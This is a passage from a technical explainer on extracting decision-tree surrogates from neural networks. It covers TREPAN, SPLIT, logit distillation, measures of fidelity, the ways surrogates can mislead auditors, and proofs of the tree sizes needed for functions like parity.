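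To expand a leaf, TREPAN finds the best question about a single feature and tries to extend it into an "at least *m* of these *n* conditions" question. At each step it can add a condition and either keep *m* the same or raise it by one. It scores candidates by gain ratio, the information gain divided by the entropy of the group sizes. In the loan example, "steady income?" scores 0.19, "at least one of steady income and low debt?" scores 0.38, and "at least two of the three conditions?" scores 1, so the search reaches the network's exact rule.

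TREPAN then keeps a new branch as a leaf if, with at least 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs that reach it get the same output. Otherwise, the branch joins the queue for expansion. The process ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its limit of 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees that C4.5 grew from the true labels. The figures are averages over repeated splits of the data.

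| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

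The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but their questions were longer. The ten in the protein-coding tree contain 36 conditions in total. The networks were tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the fidelity figures are weak evidence of how closely a 15-question tree could match a modern network.

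Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, used six tasks to test which parts of TREPAN mattered. Without generated inputs, fidelity was clearly worse on three tasks and about the same on two. On the sixth, "telephone", it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes this rise to dependencies among the task's features that TREPAN's generator did not reproduce. A similar generator for loan applications might produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The network will give an output for such an applicant, but a tree that uses questions to match that output has fewer left for real applicants.

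Craven got worse results by ignoring the data and drawing feature values uniformly from their whole range. Fidelity fell considerably on three tasks, most of all on telephone. An engineer who generates inputs should therefore model how the features vary together, and should test the tree on real inputs in any case. The order in which TREPAN expands leaves made little difference to fidelity, though it lets the user stop at any number of questions.

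### Greedy growth and the search for the best tree

A greedy algorithm never revises a question, so a poor choice near the top affects the whole tree. The alternative is to search for the best tree of a given size. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of objective described earlier, error plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, with a limit on depth.

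Exact methods solve this by breaking the problem into smaller ones and discarding any option proven to be worse than another. In the worst case, the number of smaller problems still grows as (2*k*)^*d* for *k* yes/no features and a depth limit of *d*. With 50 features and a depth of 5, that is ten billion.

Babbar and colleagues' algorithm, SPLIT, avoids most of this work. Greedy questions reduce accuracy near the top of a tree, but are usually close to the best available near the leaves. SPLIT therefore searches all combinations of questions down to a chosen "lookahead" depth, assuming that greedy growth will complete the tree below. It then replaces each greedy lower part with an optimal one.

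The loan example shows why the last stage is useful. Babbar and colleagues describe a greedy method that adds a question only if accuracy rises by more than λ. With λ at 0.01, it adds a question about income and then stops, because the second question doesn't improve accuracy. The result scores 0.27, against 0.06 for the exact six-leaf tree. With a depth limit of 3 and a lookahead of 1, SPLIT also starts with income alone. It then searches for the best subtree on each side, finds the two three-leaf subtrees that match the network, and so recovers the exact tree. A greedy method that used entropy without λ would also find the exact tree, but on some functions that method does little better than guessing.

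On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while an exact method took about 1,000. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, usually took about one second. Both produced trees with nearly the same combination of error and size as the exact method.

Babbar and colleagues cite studies that put the gain in accuracy over greedy growth at 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and as much as 10 on some datasets. Those trees were trained on true answers, so the gain in fidelity for a surrogate could be smaller or larger. A search is most worthwhile when the tree has to be small, because each wasted question then uses a larger share of what the reader can take in. SPLIT's running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so an engineer can use it with a large generated sample.

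### Training on probabilities instead of final answers

A network's final answer does not show how close the decision was. If the network gives one applicant a 99% probability of approval and another 51%, a tree trained on final answers gets the same label for both. A tree trained on the probabilities can learn that the second applicant is near the decision boundary.

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) trained trees on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In its example, a network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", 10⁻⁶ for "cow" and 10⁻⁹ for "car". The last two probabilities are almost equal, but their logits differ by 6.9, so the logits preserve the information that the image looks more like a cow than a car.

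Each input now has a list of numbers as its label, one per class, so entropy no longer applies. Liu and colleagues measured the impurity of a group of *M* inputs by the average squared distance from the group's mean:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Here *zᵢ* is the list of logits for input *i*, and *z̄* is the group's average. Each leaf stores this average, and the tree predicts the class with the highest value. The trees are otherwise ordinary, unlike soft decision trees, which send each input down several branches with different weights.

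Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and on positions from the board game Connect-4. The table gives accuracy on the true answers. For trees trained on true answers, it gives the better result from two versions, one using entropy and one using Gini impurity.

| Depth limit | MNIST, logits | MNIST, true answers | Connect-4, logits | Connect-4, true answers |
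|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.19% | 68.49% | 69.43% | 68.35% |
| 7 | 76.85% | 75.34% | 69.99% | 69.19% |
| 8 | 81.25% | 80.07% | 70.70% | 67.50% |
| 9 | 85.12% | 83.04% | 72.30% | 69.74% |
| 10 | 86.55% | 84.50% | 73.42% | 70.44% |

Training on logits helped at every depth, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of logits, because Liu and colleagues did not train a tree on the network's final answers. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the network's answers matched the true ones on 99.25% of test images. On Connect-4 they matched on only 86.62%, so some of the improvement may come from learning from the network rather than from using logits specifically.

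Liu and colleagues did not report fidelity, but it can be bounded from the MNIST figures. The depth-10 tree was right on 86.55% of images and the network was wrong on 0.75%, so the two must have agreed on between 85.8% and 87.3%. Even with up to 1,024 leaves, the tree disagreed with the network on about one image in seven.

More recent results are mixed. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) used tabular foundation models as teachers for simpler models. On five small datasets, a student network averaged an AUC of 0.829 when it learned partly from the teacher's probabilities and 0.863 when it learned only from the true labels. Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached 97.9% fidelity using only the network's chosen actions. It is therefore worth fitting a tree both ways and keeping the one with higher fidelity on fresh inputs. A tree fitted to logits in particular may use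 questions to model differences between very unlikely classes, which never change the final answer.

Tanna and colleagues also found that when they queried a foundation model on a row already in its table of labelled examples, it typically gave more than 99.9% probability to the recorded label. A tree fitted to such outputs would learn the recorded labels instead of the model's behaviour on new cases. To avoid this, they divide the data into five parts and label each part with a model that has seen only the other four. To explain one particular model, it is simpler to keep its table fixed and query the model on new rows, because the five-part method produces labels from five slightly different models.

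### Distilling into boosted trees

Tanna and colleagues mainly wanted speed. They distilled foundation models into boosted ensembles of up to 300 trees of depth 6 and tested them on 153 datasets. The best single teacher, TabICLv2, took 151 milliseconds on a GPU. Its XGBoost student took 1.9 milliseconds on one CPU core and kept 96.5% of the AUC of the best teacher on each dataset.

The benefit over training boosted trees directly was small. The student's average AUC was 0.882, compared with 0.872 for XGBoost and 0.876 for CatBoost trained on the true labels. It beat CatBoost on only 51% of the datasets, and on one with 1,558 features it did clearly worse, with an AUC of 0.950 against CatBoost's 0.978.

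Like other boosted ensembles, these students aren't readable, because following a single prediction can mean tracing as many as 300 paths of up to six questions each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes "born-again trees", a method that converts an ensemble into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. But that tree is computationally hard to find and may still be too large to read.

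### Using the network's internal representations

All the methods so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. Boix-Adserà proves that looking inside the network can make extraction much easier. If a network has learned to compute exactly what some small tree computes, recovering that tree from queries alone is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

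Each path from the top of a tree corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "steady income and low debt". Boix-Adserà adds the assumption that for every such path, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, with weights that are not too large. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, for which there is evidence from many kinds of trained network.

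To find the tree's paths, the algorithm starts with single conditions and uses a linear probe, a simple model fitted to the activations, to check whether the network represents each one. It keeps those that pass, adds one more condition to each, and probes again. The list stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of combinations with small weights. The algorithm then assembles the paths that pass into the tree that best matches the network's outputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree, but for other distributions it can grow exponentially with depth.

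Boix-Adserà tested this on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes/no features. For depths of 2 to 4, the algorithm recovered all five trees at each depth when it kept the 200 best candidates at each stage. At depth 5, with 1,000 candidates, the extracted tree matched on every test input for four of the five networks and on 97% for the other. The algorithm needed about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need. With only ten candidates, the extracted trees at depth 5 matched on between 69% and 81% of test inputs.

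These networks had learned small trees because Boix-Adserà trained them to. A network trained on real data may compute something that no small tree can express, and better access to its activations won't change that. The method also requires activations, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't use it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a condition, but not that the network uses it to reach its output.

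## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

To measure how closely a tree follows the network, an engineer runs both on fresh inputs and compares the outputs. Subhash and colleagues note that this is a comparison of two functions and that any standard measure of fit will work. The choice of measure still matters, because the same tree can score well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures of fidelity

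The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same final answer. It suits cases where people act only on that answer, such as whether to approve a loan, but it ignores how far apart the two models' probabilities are. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an approval probability above 50%. If the network gives two applicants 51% and 99% and the tree gives both 90%, the agreement rate is 100%, although the tree is 39 percentage points too high for the first applicant. If the network gives someone 51% and the tree gives 49%, that counts as a disagreement, although they differ by only 2 percentage points.

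When the probability itself matters, as when a bank charges riskier borrowers more interest, the mean squared difference is a better measure:

$$D(g,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

Here *f(xᵢ)* is the network's probability for input *i* and *g(xᵢ)* is the tree's. For the first pair of applicants, *D* is (0.39² + 0.09²)/2, or about 0.08.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) relates *D* to the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, *D* would be the amount by which the tree's expected Brier score is worse than the network's. For example, if the network gives a probability of 0.7 and the tree gives 0.9, their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, and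 the difference is 0.04, or 0.2². But the network's probabilities may be wrong, so *D* measures only the tree's distance from the network.

For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a medical cost, *D* comes out in squared dollars, which is hard to interpret. R² avoids this by dividing by the variance of the network's outputs:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{D(g,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A score of 0 means the tree does no better than giving every input the network's average output, and a negative score means it does worse.

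### How the test inputs affect the score

All three measures are averages over the test inputs, so they depend on which inputs the engineer picks. The 75% fidelity of the one-question loan tree assumed that all eight kinds of applicant were equally common. The tree disagrees with the network on two kinds: people whose only strength is a steady income, and people who lack only a steady income. The same tree would have 98% fidelity at a bank where those two kinds make up 2% of applications, but its fidelity among people whose only strength is a steady income would still be 0%.

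Burger measured this effect with local surrogates. The study used a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points, and fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, so they had little influence on the average.

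A surrogate can score very high and still be seriously wrong about a minority of cases. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke and then planted faults in copies of them. One kind of fault lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients by one unit of log-odds, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. If a surrogate matched such a model perfectly except for missing a fault that affected a tenth of the patients, and the model's log-odds had a variance of 2, the surrogate's R² would still be 0.95.

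The real surrogates in the study had scores in the same range. An analyst fitted a 42-term formula that averaged 0.959, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas, with a median of 128 terms, that averaged 0.976. Both scored lowest on neural networks, at 0.925 and 0.941. Scores like these can't rule out a fault of the kind Liu and Yang planted, but a direct search can find one. GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs by querying the models, and a script designed to look for the three kinds of fault found all 24.

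Fidelity can also fall when the population changes, for example when a bank starts lending in a new region. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) therefore reports each explanation's fidelity on the training data and on shifted data, along with the percentage drop. A bank could make the same comparison using its most recent applications or those from a single branch.

Generated inputs are a poor substitute for real ones in this test. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in US census records, and about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. When a real record has zero for both, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Drawing whole records from similar people produced no impossible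 records.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a different standard, which requires a surrogate to match the network on every input observed so far but requires no guarantee about other inputs. Any tree can meet this standard if it is allowed to grow without limit, so the standard is a weak test on its own.

### Comparing the tree with a trivial one

Suppose a bank's network refuses 90% of applicants. A tree with no questions that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 90%, though it explains nothing. A tree with a fidelity of 95% closes only half of the remaining gap:

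$$\frac{0.95-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.5$$

The one-question loan tree does equally well on this scale, because it raises fidelity from a trivial tree's 50% to 75%.

Burger generalises this calculation as target-model skill:

$$\mathrm{TMS}(g;r) = 1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

Here *r* is a reference predictor, such as the tree that refuses everyone. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 means it is no closer to the network than the reference is, and a negative value means it is further away. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, *D* is the share of cases on which two predictors disagree, so the tree above has a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. In the crescent experiment, with a constant probability as the reference, the surrogates averaged a skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the points they were meant to explain.

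Readers can interpret a skill score only if they know its reference. In the bank example, a reference that gives everyone a 10% probability of approval has a *D* of 0.09, which reduces the tree's skill to 0.44. This is also the tree's R², because R² is the skill score that uses the network's average output as its reference.

The table below shows several scores for one tree. Out of 100 applicants, the network approves 10. The tree approves 5 of those 10 and refuses everyone else.

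| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% |
| Skill compared with refusing everyone | 0.50 |
| R² | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.64 |
| F1, counting approvals | 0.67 |
| F1, counting refusals | 0.97 |
| Agreement on applicants the network approves | 50% |

Kappa discounts the agreement that two models would reach by chance if each kept its own approval rate but chose applicants at random. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 85% agreement produces a kappa of 0.700 in one case and 0.318 in another, where one answer is much more common.

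F1 combines the share of the tree's approvals that the network also gives with the share of the network's approvals that the tree also gives. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses it to measure the fidelity of extracted trees. F1 ignores cases where both models refuse, so it changes when refusals become the class of interest. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, swapping the two classes changed F1 from 0.727 to 0.984.

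The last row is the most useful for an applicant. When the network has approved someone, the tree is as likely to get that decision wrong as right.

### When a close match misses the network's advantage

Organisations usually pay for a network because it predicts better than a simple model. Eshbaugh tested whether a surrogate that closely matches the network also has that advantage, in a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The paper's "linearity score" is the R² between a network's predictions and those of the linear model that best imitates them. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs.

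On a synthetic task where the answer was *x* sin *x* plus noise, the linearity score was −0.01. Against the true answers, the network had an R² of 0.98, and a linear model trained on those answers had an R² of about −0.01. The low fidelity here correctly shows that a linear surrogate is useless.

The medical insurance surrogate described earlier is more worrying, because a reader would not suspect a problem from its score of 0.92. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage came from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

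That explains why the surrogate was less accurate than the network, but not why its R² was only 0.67 when a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. If both linear models were fitted by least squares to plentiful data of the same kind, the difference of 0.11 can come only from errors in the network that are linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. This seems unlikely, so part of the difference may come from a small test set or from the way the surrogate was fitted.

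The third dataset was California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but 0.289 at the bottom. R² can fall because the surrogate's absolute errors are larger or because the network's outputs vary less within a group, so a report on a subgroup should give *D* as well.

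At the top of the income range, the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The linearity score hardly changed because it compares the surrogate only with the network, so a stable fidelity score is not evidence that the network is still accurate.

Eshbaugh did not test trees, which can represent interactions that a linear model can't. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained on the true labels, so a surrogate can capture some of a network's advantage. An engineer can check for this by training a second tree of the same size on the true labels. If the surrogate is no more accurate than this tree, it probably hasn't captured what makes the network better.

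A faithful surrogate also reproduces any noise the network has learned. GPT-6 Astra reported 601 unexpected relationships in Liu and Yang's unaltered models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

### Matching outputs for different reasons

In Rudin's COMPAS example, a surrogate uses race to imitate a model that doesn't. A surrogate can also leave out a feature that the network does use. Suppose a network refuses every applicant from one district and approves everyone else. In the bank's records, everyone from that district rents their home and everyone else owns theirs. A tree that splits only on whether the applicant rents then has a fidelity of 100%, but an auditor who reads it will find no sign that the network discriminates by district.

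Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen using two features whose values are always equal to each other. The model uses the feature that it shouldn't and the surrogate uses the acceptable one, but their predictions always match.

The auditor could expose the difference by testing the network on a renter from another district. No such person appears in the records, so realistic test inputs can't reveal the problem. Unusual inputs are therefore useful for finding which features affect the network's output, though they are a poor basis for a fidelity score. They still don't show how the network combines those features internally.

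Features don't have to be perfectly correlated for this to matter. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a random forest for 250 people in the census data, then fitted them again after shuffling features to break the links between them. A different feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. The surrogates' mean squared difference from the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout, so fidelity was no basis for choosing between the sets of weights.

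Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They used a set of if-then rules instead of a network so that they could show the model to some participants directly.

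Next, they built three surrogates with almost the same fidelity but different features. Each of 41 students saw the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
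| Surrogate with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but a difference between 10% and 70% or more is hard to attribute to chance. The difference appeared even though participants were warned in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

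Lakkaraju and Bastani chose the features to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary surrogates have this effect. But an engineer could produce the same result by accident, for example by leaving race out of the surrogate's features as a precaution against bias. The tree then couldn't show whether the network uses race. Only one of six other students trusted the bail model when they could explore several explanations of it, including ones organised by race or gender.

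### What a fidelity report should state

A report should first state where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether any were used to fit the tree. It should list any features the tree was not allowed to use. It should give a trivial tree's score next to the fidelity score. It should also count the two kinds of disagreement separately, since wrongly telling people that the network would approve them does different harm from wrongly telling them it would refuse.

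Fidelity should also be measured separately for each group the decision affects. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained sparse trees to imitate neural networks on four datasets. On data about whether law students pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 11.5 points below the average. On the other three datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the gap was about one point. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority, and training the trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help.

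Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that matters when people use a surrogate to check a network's fairness. Suppose the network approves 50% of men and 40% of women, while the tree approves 50% and 48%. The network's gap is 10 points, but the tree's is 2. That 8-point difference exactly equals the difference between the tree's average errors for the two groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Agreement rates ignore the direction of errors, so the report should also give both models' approval rates for each group. Fidelity estimates for small groups also need a margin of error. A fidelity of 95% is uncertain by about 1.4 points with 1,000 test cases and about 6 points with 50.

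The last item is stability, or how much the tree changes when the engineer refits it to the same network using new inputs. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that an unstable tree may reflect the particular sample more than the model it imitates. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, tested this by fitting trees of depth 3 to one fixed random forest, each time with a newly generated sample that started at 1,000 inputs. They counted two trees as the same if the same features appeared in the same positions. Over 100 runs, the most common tree appeared 44% of the time on one breast cancer dataset and 11% on another.

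Their remedy is to keep enlarging the sample until a new one would be unlikely to favour a different tree. For a single rival tree, the sample size must satisfy

$$n > \frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference in average error between the two trees, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference across inputs, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% risk. If *σ* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.01, about 4,900 inputs are enough, but if *d* is 0.001, it takes about 490,000. With a limit of 100,000 inputs, the most common tree appeared in 100% and 94% of runs on the two datasets.

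A larger sample can't determine which tree to choose when several fit equally well, as the twelve exact loan trees do. The report should then say that other trees match the network equally well, and perhaps show one. Two trees can also look different but divide the inputs in much the same way. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) checks for this with the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves.

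For the bank whose network refuses 90% of applicants, a short report with invented figures might read:

We tested the tree on 5,000 real applications from the past three months, none of which we used to fit it. It agreed with the network on 95% of them, while a rule that refused everyone would have agreed on 90%. The tree approved half of the applicants the network approved and nobody the network refused. Agreement was 88% for applicants under 25 and 96% for everyone else. We fitted the tree 100 times on new samples, and 61 of the resulting trees began with the same question. The tree could not use the applicant's district, so it cannot show whether the network does.

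## Why small trees miss what networks compute

Liu and colleagues fitted a depth-10 decision tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, to a digit-recognition network, and the tree disagreed with the network on about one image in seven. More training data would not necessarily have fixed this, because a decision tree splits inputs on one feature at a time, and some calculations that a network can do with a few units require an enormous number of such splits.

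### Interactions among many features

In the loan example, an interaction kept the second question from removing any errors. Parity is the extreme case of this problem. The parity of *n* yes/no features is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so changing any one feature changes the output.

Suppose a network computes the parity of *n* features, and all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. If the path to a leaf leaves any feature untested, the inputs that reach the leaf form pairs that differ only in that feature. The network gives the two inputs in each pair opposite outputs and the leaf gives them the same one, so the leaf is right exactly half the time. If the path tests every feature, only one input reaches the leaf, and the leaf can match it. When *m* of a tree's *L* leaves test every feature, the tree's fidelity is

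$$\frac12+\frac{m}{2^{n+1}}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{L}{2^{n+1}}$$

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove the same bound in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*. For ten features and 32 leaves, it limits fidelity to 51.6%. In a balanced tree with 32 leaves, each path tests only five features, so every leaf is right half the time and fidelity is only 50%. A fidelity of 90% requires at least 820 leaves, and an exact match requires all 1,024.

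A network with ten hidden threshold units computes the same function exactly. Every unit adds up the features, counting "yes" as 1. Unit 1 outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, unit 2 outputs 1 if it is at least 2, and so on up to unit 10. If *s* features are "yes", the first *s* units output 1 and the rest output 0. The network's output is

$$h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4+\dots+h_9-h_{10}$$

where *hⱼ* is the output of unit *j*. This sum is 1 when *s* is odd and 0 when *s* is even. The whole network has 120 weights and thresholds, while the exact tree has 1,023 questions. An eleventh feature would add one hidden unit to the network, but it would double the number of leaves.

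The difference arises because a network can reuse intermediate results, while a tree records earlier answers only through the branch an input has reached. For example, when a tree computes parity, it has 32 separate branches after testing five bits. The rest of the computation depends only on whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, but the tree must repeat the remaining tests under every branch.

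To measure how much this repetition adds to a tree's size, Lyu and colleagues studied chains of small trees, in which each tree receives the previous tree's output as an extra feature. Each tree can then pass on whether the count so far is odd or even. For 20 yes/no features, they prove that a chain with at most 400 parameters can compute parity exactly. A single tree needs at least 524,288 parameters, even if it is allowed to be wrong on a quarter of inputs.

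Few real networks compute anything like parity, but milder interactions also produce large trees. Suppose a loan network checks nine conditions and approves anyone who meets at least five. A single threshold unit can apply this rule, but an exact tree needs 252 leaves. If an applicant meets exactly five conditions, losing any of them would change the decision, so the path to their leaf must test all five. There are 126 ways to meet exactly five of the nine, and no two of them can share a leaf. By the same argument, the tree needs another 126 leaves for applicants who meet exactly four conditions.

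If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, the best tree of depth five agrees with this network 78.5% of the time, far more often than any small tree can agree with parity. Most of the 252 leaves classify close cases, in which an applicant meets four or five conditions.

### Slanted boundaries

Numerical features cause a different problem. Suppose a network approves an applicant when income, *x*, is greater than debt, *y*. Both are scaled from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally likely. On a graph, the boundary between approval and refusal is the diagonal of a square. One unit can reproduce this boundary by checking whether *x* − *y* is positive.

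Each question in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, so each leaf covers a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. One way to build the staircase is to divide the *x* axis into *k* equal strips and split each strip once, at the *y* value where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, which takes 2*k* leaves.

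In each strip, the staircase and the diagonal enclose two small triangles, and the tree is wrong inside them. The two equal sides of each triangle have length 1/(2*k*), so the total area of disagreement is

$$k\times 2\times \frac12\left(\frac{1}{2k}\right)^2=\frac{1}{4k}$$

Ten leaves therefore give 5% disagreement, and 50 leaves give 1%.

No other tree with the same number of leaves does better. If the diagonal crosses a leaf's rectangle over a horizontal distance *ℓ*, the rectangle contains a square of side *ℓ* that the diagonal cuts in half. Whichever answer the leaf gives, it is wrong on an area of at least *ℓ*²/2. These distances add up to 1, so the total error is smallest, at 1/(2*L*), when they are equal for all *L* leaves. With 2*k* leaves, that is 1/(4*k*) again.

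The ten-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 5% of applicants, all of them close to the decision boundary. Among applicants whose income and debt differ by less than 0.02, the tree is wrong about 45% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A small change in debt would alter the decision for these applicants, so an explanation that is wrong about them could easily mislead them about what to change.

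The staircase needs more leaves when the boundary depends on more features. Halving the disagreement takes about twice as many leaves with two features, four times as many with three, and 512 times as many with ten. A tree could avoid the staircase by comparing weighted sums of features with thresholds, but its splits would be harder to read.

The number of features also matters when a network predicts a quantity. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) considers functions whose output changes by a limited amount per unit of distance between inputs. A grid that divides the input space into boxes, each with a constant value, can approximate such a function. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the error must never exceed 0.1. Rao's construction then uses 64 boxes for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten. These numbers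 are always enough, but many functions need far fewer. For instance, if only two of the ten features affect the output, 64 boxes are enough.

### Small trees that greedy growth misses

Sometimes a small, accurate tree exists and the algorithm fails to find it. Suppose a network takes ten yes/no features as input and approves when exactly one of the first two is "yes", regardless of the other eight. A tree with four leaves matches this network exactly.

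The network approves half of all inputs, and it also approves half of each group after a first split on any feature. The information gain is therefore zero for all ten features, so a greedy algorithm cannot distinguish the two that matter when it chooses the first split. If it happens to choose one of them, the other then has the highest possible gain and the tree is soon complete. If it keeps choosing irrelevant features, it tests all eight on every path before it reaches the relevant ones, and the exact tree has 1,024 leaves.

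*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) analyses a greedy algorithm that chooses questions by influence. A feature's influence is the probability that changing it alone changes the output. In this example, the two relevant features have an influence of 1 and the others 0, so the algorithm builds the four-leaf tree. Estimating influence requires outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. An engineer can get these outputs by running the network, but a bank's loan records rarely contain such pairs.

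Choosing by influence does not always work either. Blanc and colleagues prove that for some functions with an exact tree of *s* leaves, this algorithm's exact tree grows exponentially with *s*. Accepting some disagreement helps, but for some functions the approximate tree still has at least

$$s^{\tilde\Omega(\log s)}$$

leaves. The symbol Ω̃ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The exponent increases with *s*, so the size eventually exceeds *s*², *s*³ and every other fixed power. There is a similar upper limit, which does not depend on the number of features.

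Blanc and colleagues also prove a weaker lower bound for a broad class of greedy algorithms that includes ID3, C4.5 and CART, but the tree's size can still exceed every fixed power of *s*. The bound holds even for some monotone functions, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. Researchers had conjectured that greedy growth works well on monotone functions. The loan network is monotone, but monotonicity alone does not protect a credit model from this problem. However, the hard functions in the proofs are special constructions, and the hidden constants mean the bounds can't be used to predict how many unnecessary leaves CART would grow for a particular network.

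SPLIT, the search algorithm described earlier, would find the four-leaf tree for the ten-feature example with a lookahead of one question. If the output were the parity of three features, SPLIT would need a lookahead of two, because the gain stays at zero until only one relevant feature is left to ask about. A longer search can't help with ten-feature parity because no small tree exists for it.

### Writing the whole network as a tree

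It is also possible to convert many networks into trees exactly, without fitting anything. The usual method applies to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once someone knows which units have positive sums, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The conversion works as follows:

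1. For each unit in the first layer, add a question that asks whether its weighted sum is positive.
2. On each branch, use the answers to rewrite every second-layer sum as a weighted sum of the original features, then ask whether each of those is positive.
3. Repeat this for every later layer. At each leaf, write down the formula that gives the network's output.

For example, a network with two ReLU units can calculate the distance between two numbers as max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*). A tree with one question per unit could have four leaves, but one question is enough because *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* can't both be positive. If *x* is greater than *y*, the leaf holds the formula *x* − *y*, and otherwise it holds *y* − *x*.

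In general, a network with *N* units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of positive and non-positive sums. With 40 units, that is about 1.1 trillion. Many combinations are impossible, as in the example. For a network with one hidden layer and *d* input features, the number that can occur is at most

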